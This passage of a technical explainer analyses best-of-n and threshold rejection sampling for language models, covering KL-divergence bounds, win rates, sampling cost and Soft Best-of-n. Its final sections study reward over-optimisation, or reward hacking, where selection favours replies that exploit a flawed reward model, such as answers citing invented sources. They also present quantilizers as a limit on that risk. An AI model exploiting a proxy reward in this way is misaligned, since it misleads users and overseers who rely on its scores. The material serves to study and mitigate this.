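This proof assumes a finite number of possible replies, each with a different score. Mroueh removes both restrictions by using the *data processing inequality*, which states that passing two random variables through the same procedure can't increase the KL divergence between them. He starts with n exponential random variables. The KL divergence of their maximum from a single one is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. He then converts the variables to scores, and the scores to replies. The formula is exact if every reply has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

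The earlier comparison with reinforcement learning still holds after the correction. If the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the baseline, then best-of-n was even closer to it than *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported. Beirami and colleagues make the same point about later studies, whose graphs of reward against KL divergence may understate how well best-of-n performs but don't overstate it.

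### When the formula is far off

The bound can be very loose. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two replies, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad reply only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of the best-of-n output, so it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases.

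| n | KL formula | Ten equally likely replies | Two equally likely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

For every model, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base distribution has a ceiling. Suppose the highest-scoring reply has probability ε under the base model. Best-of-n can at most make that reply certain, which multiplies its probability by 1/ε, and it multiplies the probability of every other reply by a smaller factor. So the KL divergence never exceeds ln(1/ε), however many replies the developer draws. If a model answers a factual question with the same sentence 80% of the time and that sentence scores highest, the ceiling is 0.22 nats.

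The win rate also has a ceiling of 1 − ε/2, where ε is the top reply's probability, because the top reply ties with itself. The ceiling is 95% with ten equally likely replies and 75% with two. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is also only an upper bound on the win rate.

A divergence that has levelled off can rise again as n increases. In another example from the same paper, a model has five possible replies. The best one has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, the true divergence is 1.4 nats, barely above the ln 4 that would result from always choosing the best of the four common replies, while the formula gives 3.6. At n = 10,000, the filter has a 63% chance of finding the rare reply, and the true divergence is 5.7 nats. As n grows further, it approaches a ceiling of 9.2. A developer who tested only up to n = 100 might conclude that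 further draws changed nothing, which would be a serious mistake if the score greatly overrated the rare reply.

### Checking whether the formula applies

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely reply. So the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1.

If the model gives each token in a 100-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003. If no reply is more likely than that, the formula's error is at most 0.013 nats at n = 16 and 0.21 nats at n = 64. At n = 1,000 the bound is 53 nats, which is useless because the formula gives only 5.91. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the most likely replies even more likely, which weakens the bound at every n.

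The full theorem gives a tighter limit on the error by replacing δ with the probability that two independent draws produce the same reply. Multiplying that probability by n(n − 1)/2 gives the expected number of identical pairs among n draws, and the error is at most four times that number. A developer can estimate this limit without computing any probabilities by running best-of-n on typical prompts and counting identical pairs. An average of one identical pair per hundred batches of n draws would mean an error of at most 0.04 nats.

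The formula can still be accurate when duplicates are frequent, because the limit on its error can be far larger than the actual error. For best-of-4 on the ten replies, the limit is 2.4 nats and the actual error is less than 0.01. The limit also ignores which replies repeat, although duplicates among low-scoring replies matter much less than duplicates of the reply that usually wins.

Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts that produce little variety in replies, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at about 20 draws. They call the prompts cherry-picked. In the first test, the score was the reply's log-probability, so the most likely reply always ranked first and the ceiling was as low as possible. A second test, with a score that favoured short replies, gave similar results.

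Gao and colleagues' largest test used n = 60,000, so the guarantee would require every reply to have a probability far below 1/n², or one in 3.6 billion. Most long replies probably meet that condition. But the prompts covered a broad range of instructions, and any with one-word answers would have lowered the true average KL divergence below 10 nats.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

When the formula is doubtful, a developer can estimate the divergence by running the filter. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only the base model's probability for the reply that won, which is the product of the model's token probabilities at the deployment settings. If that probability is ε and f = (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that n draws all miss the reply, the estimate is

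f × (ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/ε)

The second term treats the winner as the single highest-scoring reply, which has probability 1 − f after filtering. The first term treats everything below that reply as continuous. The estimate equals the KL formula when ε is close to zero, and it is zero when ε is 1. The developer computes the estimate for many batches and averages the results.

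For best-of-16 on the ten equally likely replies, the estimate is 1.76 nats, between the true value of 1.73 and the formula's 1.84. With two replies and n = 4, the winner always has ε = 0.5, so the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46.

In all these cases the estimate is slightly too high. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They haven't proved this, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of randomly generated distributions. They prove that the expression is an upper bound when ε is the probability of the best possible reply, but a developer usually doesn't know that probability.

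Estimates from single batches can vary widely. In the five-reply example at n = 10,000, a batch that finds the rare reply gives an estimate of 8.2 nats, and one that misses it gives 1.4. The average over many batches is 5.68, close to the true 5.67, but the average over a handful could fall almost anywhere between 1.4 and 8.2. The estimator also can't detect a rare high-scoring reply that no batch has found.

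For a threshold filter that each reply passes with probability p, the number of draws is enough to estimate ln(1/p). If the first reply to pass is draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), taken as zero when M = 1, has an expected value of exactly ln(1/p).

#### Best-of-n on blocks

A developer can also apply best-of-n repeatedly within one reply, for example by drawing n blocks of 32 tokens, keeping the best, and continuing from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is then at most the average number of blocks times (ln n − (n − 1)/n). For a reply of 128 tokens and n = 4, this limit is 2.5 nats, the same as for best-of-34 on whole replies, but the base model generates only as much text as for best-of-4. Selecting block by block with a small n can therefore shift the distribution far more than the first table suggests.

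### Ties and pass/fail scores

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong gives only two scores, so ties are normal. Suppose each sampled answer is marked right with probability p.

When the score is only pass or fail, all passing draws tie for first place, and best-of-n returns one of them, usually the first in the list or a random one. Neither rule depends on the text, so the result follows the filtered distribution. At least one of the n draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single draw passes. Otherwise, best-of-n returns a draw that failed.

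A threshold filter capped at n draws does exactly the same, if its fallback is to return one of the rejected replies. Under both filters, the probability ratio is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p for every passing reply and (1 − p)^(n−1) for every failing one. The only difference is in the number of draws. Best-of-n always makes n, while the threshold filter stops at the first pass. With p = 0.05, the results are:

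| n | Returns a rejected reply | KL divergence (nats) | Average draws, capped threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 44% | 1.01 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 3.8% | 2.73 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 3.00 | 20.0 |

On this prompt, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer 44% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes 90 draws. The win rate at n = 16 is 75%, rather than the 94% given by n/(n + 1), and the KL divergence is 1.01 nats instead of 1.84. As n increases, the divergence approaches ln(1/p), the value for a threshold filter without a cap.

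The equivalence depends on breaking ties without regard to the text. If the developer instead picks the shortest passing answer, the system is running best-of-n on a finer score that also ranks passing answers by length. The KL formula still limits the total shift, but the filter no longer preserves the proportions among passing answers.

Many scores fall between these extremes. Suppose a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, never gives more than 9, and gives a 9 to 30% of the replies to a prompt. Best-of-16 returns a reply graded 9 99.7% of the time, and the replies graded 9 keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is about 1.2 nats, close to its maximum of ln(1/0.3), so raising n from 16 to 64 would take four times as much compute and leave the output distribution almost unchanged.

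A developer can also create ties on purpose by rounding the score to pass or fail. If only acceptability matters, this filters out unacceptable replies just as well and changes the distribution less. In the ten-reply example, best-of-4 returns an unacceptable reply 0.16% of the time with either score. With the pass-or-fail score, each of the eight acceptable replies has a probability of 12.48%, instead of a range from 0.65% to 34.39%, and the KL divergence falls from 0.63 to 0.21 nats.

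A classifier's raw scores also need rounding. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99 may both mean that a reply is harmless, but best-of-n will always pick the reply with 0.99 over the one with 0.97.

### The same shift on every prompt

When scores don't tie and the model rarely repeats itself, the KL divergence and the win rate depend only on n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), which argues that best-of-n is nearly optimal for its KL divergence, gives both as constants that hold for any set of prompts. The developer can therefore calculate the shift before seeing any traffic, which isn't possible with an absolute threshold.

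But best-of-n applies that shift whether or not the model is likely to give a toxic reply to the prompt. For the gardening question from earlier, the toxicity threshold moves the distribution by only 0.02 nats. Best-of-16 on the classifier's raw rating moves it by 1.84 nats, and half of the replies it returns come from the 4% that the classifier rates least toxic. Nearly all the other replies were harmless too, so the user gets a much narrower selection of gardening advice with almost no reduction in risk.

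If every reply to a prompt is acceptable, the threshold filter accepts the first draw and leaves the distribution unchanged, but best-of-16 still shifts it by a KL divergence of 1.84 nats.

On the abusive prompt, where only 5% of replies pass, best-of-16 also shifts the distribution by 1.84 nats, less than the 3.0 nats needed to make every reply acceptable. In 44% of runs, the same rate as with a pass/fail score, all 16 draws fail and the filter returns the least toxic of them.

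Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the differences between them has no effect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes this as an advantage. But it also means that best-of-16 makes the top reply 16 times as likely whether the replies to a prompt score between 3.200 and 3.201 or between −5 and 5. In the first case, the differences may be only noise in the reward model.

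Best-of-n changes the output distribution less on prompts where the base model often repeats the same reply or where many replies tie for the top score. Repetition isn't evidence of quality, since a model may give the same wrong answer 90% of the time and leave best-of-n little to choose from. If a model writes a thousand different good answers with distinct scores, best-of-n shifts the distribution by the full amount.

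## Comparing reward, distribution shift and sampling cost

A threshold filter that accepts the top 16% of replies to a prompt shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as best-of-16. When replies are compared by score, the filter's replies beat a fresh reply from the base model 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. But the filter needs 6.3 draws on average instead of 16. Best-of-n has a higher win rate than the threshold filter at the same KL divergence, but a lower one at the same average number of draws.

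These figures assume that no two replies tie and that the developer knows where the top 16% begins on each prompt.

### The highest win rate at each KL divergence

Both filters reweight the base model's replies, so the best possible reweighting sets a limit on how well either can do. Let g(u) be the ratio of reweighted to base probability for replies with quantile rank u. Under g, the win rate W is the average of u, and the KL divergence is the average of ln g(u). The best reweighting maximises W for a given KL divergence d.

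The solution is an *exponential tilt* of the quantile rank, which multiplies each reply's base probability by e^(cu) and rescales:

t(u) = e^(cu) / Z, where Z = (e^c − 1)/c

The constant c sets the strength of the tilt. To prove that nothing does better, take any other filter g and average ln(g(u)/t(u)) over the replies it returns. The result is

KL(g, t) = KL(g, base) − c·W(g) + ln Z

Rearranging gives c·W(g) = d + ln Z − KL(g, t) for every filter g whose KL divergence from the base model is d. On the right-hand side, only KL(g, t) differs between these filters, and it is never negative. If c is chosen so that the tilt t also has divergence d, the win rate is therefore highest when g is t, which makes KL(g, t) zero. The win rate is then 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c, and the divergence is c times the win rate, minus ln Z.

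*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives this optimum and compares it with best-of-n. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. The table adds the threshold filter at the same KL divergence. The replies this filter accepts have quantile ranks spread evenly between 1 − p and 1, where p is the acceptance rate, so its win rate is 1 − p/2.

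| KL divergence (nats) | Optimal tilt | Best-of-n | Threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% (n = 2) | 58.8% (p = 82%) |
| 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% (n = 4) | 73.5% (p = 53%) |
| 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% (n = 16) | 92.0% (p = 16%) |
| 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% (n = 64) | 97.9% (p = 4.2%) |

Best-of-n comes so close to the optimal tilt because it is also an exponential tilt, but of the logarithm of the quantile rank, as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out. It multiplies the base probability of a reply at quantile rank u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n − 1)·ln u). When u is near 1, ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so the two tilts have nearly the same shape. For large n, almost every returned reply has a rank near 1. At n = 2, many returned replies have lower ranks, where the curves differ. Best-of-2 multiplies the base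 probability of the very lowest replies by almost 0 and that of the very highest by about 2. The optimal tilt multiplies them by 0.26 and 2.55.

At small shifts, the threshold filter's win rate is well below the optimum, by almost nine percentage points in the first row. For a large KL divergence d, the threshold filter falls short of a 100% win rate by e^(−d)/2, which is about e/2, or 1.36, times the shortfall of about e^(−d−1) for both the optimum and best-of-n.

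#### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that scores are continuous, with no ties, and that no single reply makes up a large share of the base model's output. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the same tilt from a more general training objective and notes that it is only approximately optimal when outputs are discrete. The approximation should be good for long, varied replies. With a pass/fail score, any two filters that only raise the share of passing replies have the same win rate at the same KL divergence, so the comparison cannot rank them.

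The result also depends on measuring success by win rate, which counts narrow and wide wins equally, so the optimum ignores how far apart the scores are. If the goal is a high average score instead, the same proof applies with the raw score r in place of u, and the optimal tilt is exp(r/λ) for some constant λ. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves this for any bounded reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets this distribution.

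Best-of-n can be far from that second optimum. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three replies, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 shifts the distribution by 0.42 nats and averages a score of 0.24, while a tilt of the raw score with the same KL divergence averages 0.32. Much of the shift under best-of-4 comes from the middle reply, which rises from 20% to 50% because it outranks the common one, although it scores only slightly higher. The tilt leaves the middle reply at about 19% and returns the best one 34% of the time, compared with 19% for best-of-4.

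#### Long replies

Theory suggests that best-of-n also approaches the second optimum when replies are long. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study replies of m tokens and let n grow as exp(mδ), so that the allowed shift is δ nats per token. They prove that any method within the KL limit whose average reward is close to the optimum must have a distribution close to the optimal tilt. They also show that best-of-n achieves the same reward per token as the tilt when m is very large. Together, these results imply that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero.

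The theorem assumes that each token is drawn independently and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. Real language models satisfy neither assumption. The required n is also very large, about 22,000 draws for a 100-token reply at 0.1 nats per token. Because the theorem divides the divergence between the two distributions by the reply length m, the total divergence could keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

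The same paper reports small numerical tests with more encouraging results than the theorem. With a random distribution and random rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes it stayed below 0.5 nats, though 0.5 is large when the distributions have often moved only 1 or 2 nats from the base model.

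*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. It lets each token depend on the preceding context and the reward be a sum over adjacent pairs, and the per-token divergence still goes to zero. It also finds that best-of-n equals the tilt of the raw score at a finite n exactly when the scores have a maximum and the distance below that maximum follows an exponential distribution. The raw score is then a constant plus a multiple of ln u, so tilting by the raw score is the same as tilting by ln u. A developer could check this condition by plotting the scores of a few hundred replies to one prompt. If a few replies score far above the rest, as in the three-reply example, best-of-n is a poor substitute for the tilt.

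### Why both filters can be optimal

The earlier proof showed that the threshold filter has the smallest KL divergence among distributions that never return a failing reply, so its lower win rate in the table doesn't contradict that proof. The rank tilt may return any reply, including a failing one, and has the highest win rate among distributions with a given KL divergence.

Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n both come from the same formula, with different values assigned to replies. If a reply's value is its quantile rank, the best trade-off between value and KL divergence is the rank tilt, which best-of-n closely matches. If every passing reply has value 1 and every failing reply has value 0, the best trade-off is a tilt that raises the probability of every passing reply by the same factor. This tilt approaches the threshold filter as the penalty on KL divergence shrinks to zero.

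At a shift of 1.84 nats, the threshold filter always returns a reply from the top 16%, while best-of-16 misses the top 16% in 6.2% of cases. Lowering that rate to 0.1% takes 40 draws and a shift of 2.71 nats. But best-of-16 returns a reply from the top 1% in 14.9% of cases, compared with 6.3% for the threshold filter. As in the ten-reply example, this helps only if the highest-ranked replies really are better.

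### Matching the filters on cost

Best-of-16 samples all 16 replies even if the second is in the top 1%, while a threshold filter stops at the first reply that passes. The next table compares best-of-16 with threshold filters set to match it on one measure at a time.

| Filter | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Threshold, same KL divergence | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |
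| Threshold, same win rate | 8.5 | 2.14 | 94.1% |
| Threshold, same average draws | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |

A threshold filter matches the win rate of best-of-n with an average of (n + 1)/2 draws, close to half as many, but for large n its KL divergence is about 0.31 nats higher. With an average of n draws, the filter nearly halves the shortfall from a 100% win rate, from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(2n), but its KL divergence is almost a full nat higher than that of best-of-n.

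The threshold filter's running time also varies. With an acceptance rate of 1/16, it stops within five draws on 28% of requests, but takes more than 16 draws on 36% and more than 48 on 4.5%.

#### The same choice in economics

Economists have long studied this choice as a search problem. In fixed-sample search, a buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, then takes the lowest price. In sequential search, the buyer asks one seller at a time and stops at the first price below a reservation price. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects language model sampling to this literature, citing work by George Stigler in 1961 and Martin Weitzman in 1979.

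Weitzman's version is called Pandora's Box. Each box costs c to open and holds a random reward, and the searcher keeps the best reward found, minus the costs. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each draw from a language model as a box. If the distribution of rewards is known and every draw costs the same, the optimal rule is to draw until a reward reaches a fixed level τ, defined by

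average of max(r − τ, 0) = c

τ is the score at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals the sampling cost of that draw. The optimal rule is therefore a threshold filter that accepts the first draw to score at least τ. The searcher may return to an earlier draw but never needs to, because all earlier draws scored below τ.

If the reward is the quantile rank, the condition becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = c, so τ = 1 − √(2c). Suppose we deduct 0.2 percentage points of win rate for each draw, so c = 0.002. The filter should then accept the top 6.3% of replies. It makes 15.8 draws on average, and its win rate is 96.8%, or 93.7% after the deduction. For best-of-n, the best fixed n is 21, which gives a win rate of 95.5%, or 91.3% after the deduction.

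This rule accounts for sampling cost but not for the shift away from the base model. A developer who cares about both can't choose the right threshold from c alone.

#### When the score distribution is unknown

The developer has to estimate where the top 6.3% of scores begins from the same draws that the filter is meant to reduce. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper tail as scores arrive, by exponentiating them and fitting an exponential distribution to those above the median. They then compute an upper confidence bound on τ and stop once the best reply so far exceeds it. Using the upper bound makes the rule less likely to stop after only a few replies.

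Scores aren't comparable between prompts, so each one is converted to an estimated probability that a user would accept the reply. A reply at the 99th percentile for its prompt is treated as certain to be accepted.

The experiments tested the adaptive rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, using 960 stored replies for each combination. To reach the same estimated acceptance rate, the rule needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than best-of-n, with larger savings at stricter targets. With equal average budgets, it beat best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, counting each tie as half a win. The savings in draws are well below the theoretical 50%, partly because the rule has to use some draws to learn the distribution.

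Wan and colleagues instead assume that the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. Their method, BEACON, makes three draws, then updates its estimates after each further draw. It stops when the expected gain from another draw falls below the sampling cost, or after 32 draws. On a set of mathematics problems, BEACON with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.5 draws and answered 54.0% correctly, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32 with the same reward model. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 15.8 draws and answered 32.8% correctly, compared with 33.4% for best-of-32.

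A perfect threshold saves at most half the sampling when it reaches the same average quantile rank as best-of-n. BEACON can save 80% because it works with raw scores, so it stops early on prompts where the replies all score about the same and a higher rank would gain little. It also lost about a percentage point of accuracy on Qwen.

### Parallel hardware

Comparing the methods by number of draws favours the threshold filter because it leaves out waiting time. A server with spare capacity can generate all 16 candidates for best-of-16 at once, in little more time than the longest one takes. A threshold filter with the same win rate needs 8.5 draws on average, and if the server makes them one after another, the user waits about eight times as long.

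Drawing samples in batches shortens the wait but reduces or eliminates the saving in draws over best-of-16. The same filter needs an average of 1.6 rounds and 12.6 draws with batches of 8, and 1.2 rounds and 18.5 draws with batches of 16.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, the method compares the cost of a second with its expected benefit. If the best reply so far has quantile rank u, a second batch of N replies raises the rank on average by

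N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

A second batch of eight replies has an expected gain of 3.2 percentage points if the best reply so far is at the 90th percentile, but only 0.15 points if it is at the 98th. The method also measures how long the first batch took. If the first batch was slow, the server is probably busy and a second would be slow too, so the method requires a larger expected gain before continuing.

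In simulations that used stored scores and ignored waiting time, an ideal one-at-a-time rule would match the quality of best-of-40 with 48.75% fewer draws. Limiting the rule to two batches reduced the saving to 25.0%, even with the exact rank of every reply. With estimated ranks, the saving fell to 10.1%.

When Jacobson and colleagues counted waiting time, the savings from the two-batch method depended on the server. They valued a second of waiting as much as 10 or 100 extra replies. If a batch took the same time whatever its size, the method saved at most 0.5% of the combined cost of sampling and waiting. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the batch, it saved 14% and 28% at the two valuations. A developer with idle hardware and impatient users thus has little reason to give up best-of-n, while one whose servers are always full can use every saved draw for another request. Jacobson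 and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on a live server, and they note that it makes the quality of a reply depend on how busy the server was when the request arrived.

*Speculative rejection* also saves computation, by abandoning weak replies before they are finished. It starts all n replies in parallel, scores the partial texts, and drops those that seem unlikely to score highest. If it drops 8 of 16 replies after a quarter of their length, it generates as much text as ten full replies. But it drops replies that start badly and would have ended well, so its output matches that of best-of-n only to the extent that early scores predict final ones.

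### Filtering first, then ranking

A developer can combine the two filters by drawing until k replies pass a threshold, then returning the highest-scoring of the k. The KL divergences add:

KL = ln(1/p) + ln k − (k − 1)/k

The first term is the threshold filter's shift from the base model, and the rest is the shift that best-of-k adds to the filtered distribution. The sum holds even if the two steps use different scores, as long as the ranking score has no ties. The average number of draws is k/p.

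In the ten-reply example, best-of-4 returns an unacceptable reply 0.16% of the time. Removing ranks 1 and 2 first and then taking the best of four remaining replies reduces that to zero, but requires five draws on average instead of four.

If the same score is used to set the threshold and to rank the accepted replies, the win rate is 1 − p/(k + 1). Accepting the top half and taking the best of eight requires 16 draws on average, wins 94.4% of the time and shifts the distribution by 1.90 nats. Best-of-17 has the same win rate at 1.89 nats. The threshold barely lowers the win rate for a given shift here, because best-of-17 almost never returns a reply from the bottom half anyway.

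Combining a threshold with best-of-n ranking is more useful when the two steps use different scores, such as a safety classifier for the threshold and a reward model for the ranking. Small differences in safety rating then don't affect the ranking of replies that pass, and a reply rated unsafe is rejected however high its reward. For example, Google's dialogue model LaMDA (2022) generated several candidates, discarded those with a predicted safety below a threshold, and ranked the rest by quality.

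Collecting a fixed number of safe replies can take many draws on difficult prompts. If only 5% of replies pass the safety threshold, finding 16 takes 320 draws on average, and the total shift is 4.83 nats. Drawing a fixed batch and ranking the survivors, as LaMDA did, keeps the number of draws constant, but the strength of the ranking then varies with the number of survivors. A batch of 16 on that prompt has 0.8 survivors on average, so there are usually too few to rank, and 44% of the time no reply passes. If the same score filters and ranks a fixed batch, the threshold matters only if every candidate fails, since the top candidate would otherwise win anyway.

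### Soft Best-of-n

Soft Best-of-n, the randomised version of best-of-n from Verdun and colleagues, returns candidate i of the n draws with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / (exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ))

where r is the score and λ is the temperature. As λ approaches zero, the highest score always wins and the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, every candidate becomes equally likely, which gives back the base model. If two candidates score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one wins 73% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 55% at λ = 0.5.

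For a fixed λ, the output approaches the tilt of the raw score as n increases. Verdun and colleagues prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilt from the method's output is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

They also show that in general no bound can shrink faster than 1/n. At λ = 0.5 and n = 16, the bound is 0.09 nats, so the output is close to the ideal tilt. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee would require about 64,000 candidates, because a strong tilt depends on rare, high-scoring replies and the method can only return replies it has drawn.

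In the earlier three-reply example, ordinary best-of-n stays well below the best possible average score for its KL divergence until n is about 50. Soft Best-of-n can get close to the optimum at much smaller KL divergences. The tilt that averaged 0.32 corresponds to λ = 0.34, and with 100 candidates Soft Best-of-n is within 0.02 nats of it.

That is a lot of sampling for a shift of only 0.42 nats. If the developer knows the highest possible score, classical rejection sampling with the exponential acceptance rule from the first section gives exactly the same tilt, and in this example it needs 6.8 draws on average. Reward models usually have no known maximum, and a fixed batch is easier to run in parallel, so Soft Best-of-n is still more practical for many scores. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, Soft Best-of-n depends on the scale of the score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving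 λ, and a temperature that suits one prompt may tilt the outputs far too much or too little for another.

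## What happens when the score is wrong

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to confident answers that cite an invented source, and these make up 0.1% of the base model's replies to a prompt. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever any of its n draws is one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 6.2% for best-of-64 and 63% for best-of-1,000. Rejection sampling with a threshold that passes half of all replies returns one only 0.2% of the time.

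Threshold filters aren't always safer than best-of-n. A threshold that passes only the top 1/64 of replies returns the faulty type 6.4% of the time, slightly more often than best-of-64, and one that passes only the top 0.1% returns only faulty replies. A threshold protects against the fault when it is mild and fixed. Drawing more replies then only makes it more likely that one passes, whereas increasing n makes best-of-n more likely to return a faulty reply.

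A mild threshold also gives up quality. Suppose an ordinary reply's true quality equals its quantile rank u, and a faulty reply has a true quality of zero. The average true quality is then n/(n + 1) × 0.999^(n+1) for best-of-n, and about 1 − p/2 − 0.001/p for a threshold filter with acceptance rate p.

| Filter | Average draws | Win rate by the score | Returns the fault | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
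| Base model | 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 94.1% | 1.6% | 92.5% |
| Best-of-31 | 31 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 93.8% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 98.5% | 6.2% | 92.3% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| Threshold, top half | 2 | 75.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |
| Threshold, top 1/16 | 16 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Threshold, top 1/64 | 64 | 99.2% | 6.4% | 92.8% |

The true quality of replies selected by best-of-n peaks at n = 31 and drops below that of an unfiltered reply at about n = 700, although the score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this *over-optimisation*, meaning that raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Many papers call it reward hacking.

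If each draw from the base model hits the fault with probability ε, best-of-n loses about 1/n of the possible quality by searching too little and about nε by finding the fault. The total loss is smallest near n = 1/√ε, so when the fault is ten times as rare, the best n is only about three times as large.

These results depend on the fault having the very highest scores. If the fault scores at the 90th percentile instead, best-of-64 makes it about 12 times rarer, because it nearly always selects a higher-scoring reply. The top-half threshold still doubles the fault's probability. Best-of-64 protects better than the threshold against faults up to about the 95th percentile, but worse against faults above that.

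### Limits on any fault

As shown earlier, best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely, and a threshold filter can make it at most 1/p times as likely. Both limits also apply to faulty replies, no matter how highly the score ranks them.

The same limits apply when harm varies in severity. If each reply's harm is measured as a number that is zero or more, the average harm of the filtered replies is at most n times the base model's average under best-of-n, and at most 1/p times that average under a threshold filter. These limits hold even if the score ignores harm completely.

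If a developer doesn't know which replies are harmful, the only way to guarantee that average harm is at most 16 times the base model's is to make no reply more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base model. Otherwise, all of the harm could come from a reply that exceeds this limit. To get the highest average score within the limit, the developer should make the top-scoring replies 16 times as likely, starting with the highest score, until their probabilities add up to 1. These are the top 1/16 of the base model's replies, which is what a threshold filter with p = 1/16 returns.

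Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule for software agents and called it a *quantilizer*. It ranks actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability under a base distribution. When q = p, it is a threshold filter. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that drew from the top 1% of human trading strategies would cause crashes at most 100 times as often as people using the full range of strategies.

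Best-of-16 has the same maximum ratio of 16, but only a reply at the very top of the scale reaches it. The top-1/16 threshold filter uses the same number of draws on average, returns the fault equally often, and has higher true quality in the table (95.3% against 92.5%). Its KL divergence is larger, but when any reply could be the harmful one, the maximum ratio matters more than the KL divergence, which averages over all returned replies. A developer who knew only that a filter had moved the distribution by 1.84 nats, as best-of-16 does, couldn't rule out that it returned the fault 36% of the time.

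The guarantee only limits how much the filter can multiply the base model's fault rate, so its value depends on that rate. Doubling a 0.1% fault rate may be tolerable, but doubling a 10% rate probably isn't. The guarantee also weakens as the threshold rises, since a filter that accepts one reply in a million could make a fault a million times as likely. If the threshold is a fixed score, the acceptance rate p varies by prompt, so a filter that is mild on most prompts can be very strict on a few.

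### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues carried out the standard early study of over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy and scored the winning replies with the gold model.

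The gold score first rose with n and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curve for the gain in gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 64, the curve gives best-of-4 about 70% of the maximum gain and best-of-1,000 about 87%. The whole gain disappears only at about 890,000 draws. By this curve, moderately overshooting the best n does little damage, in contrast to the single severe fault above, where best-of-1,000 did worse than no filter.

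Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference. A larger base model gained less from filtering, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

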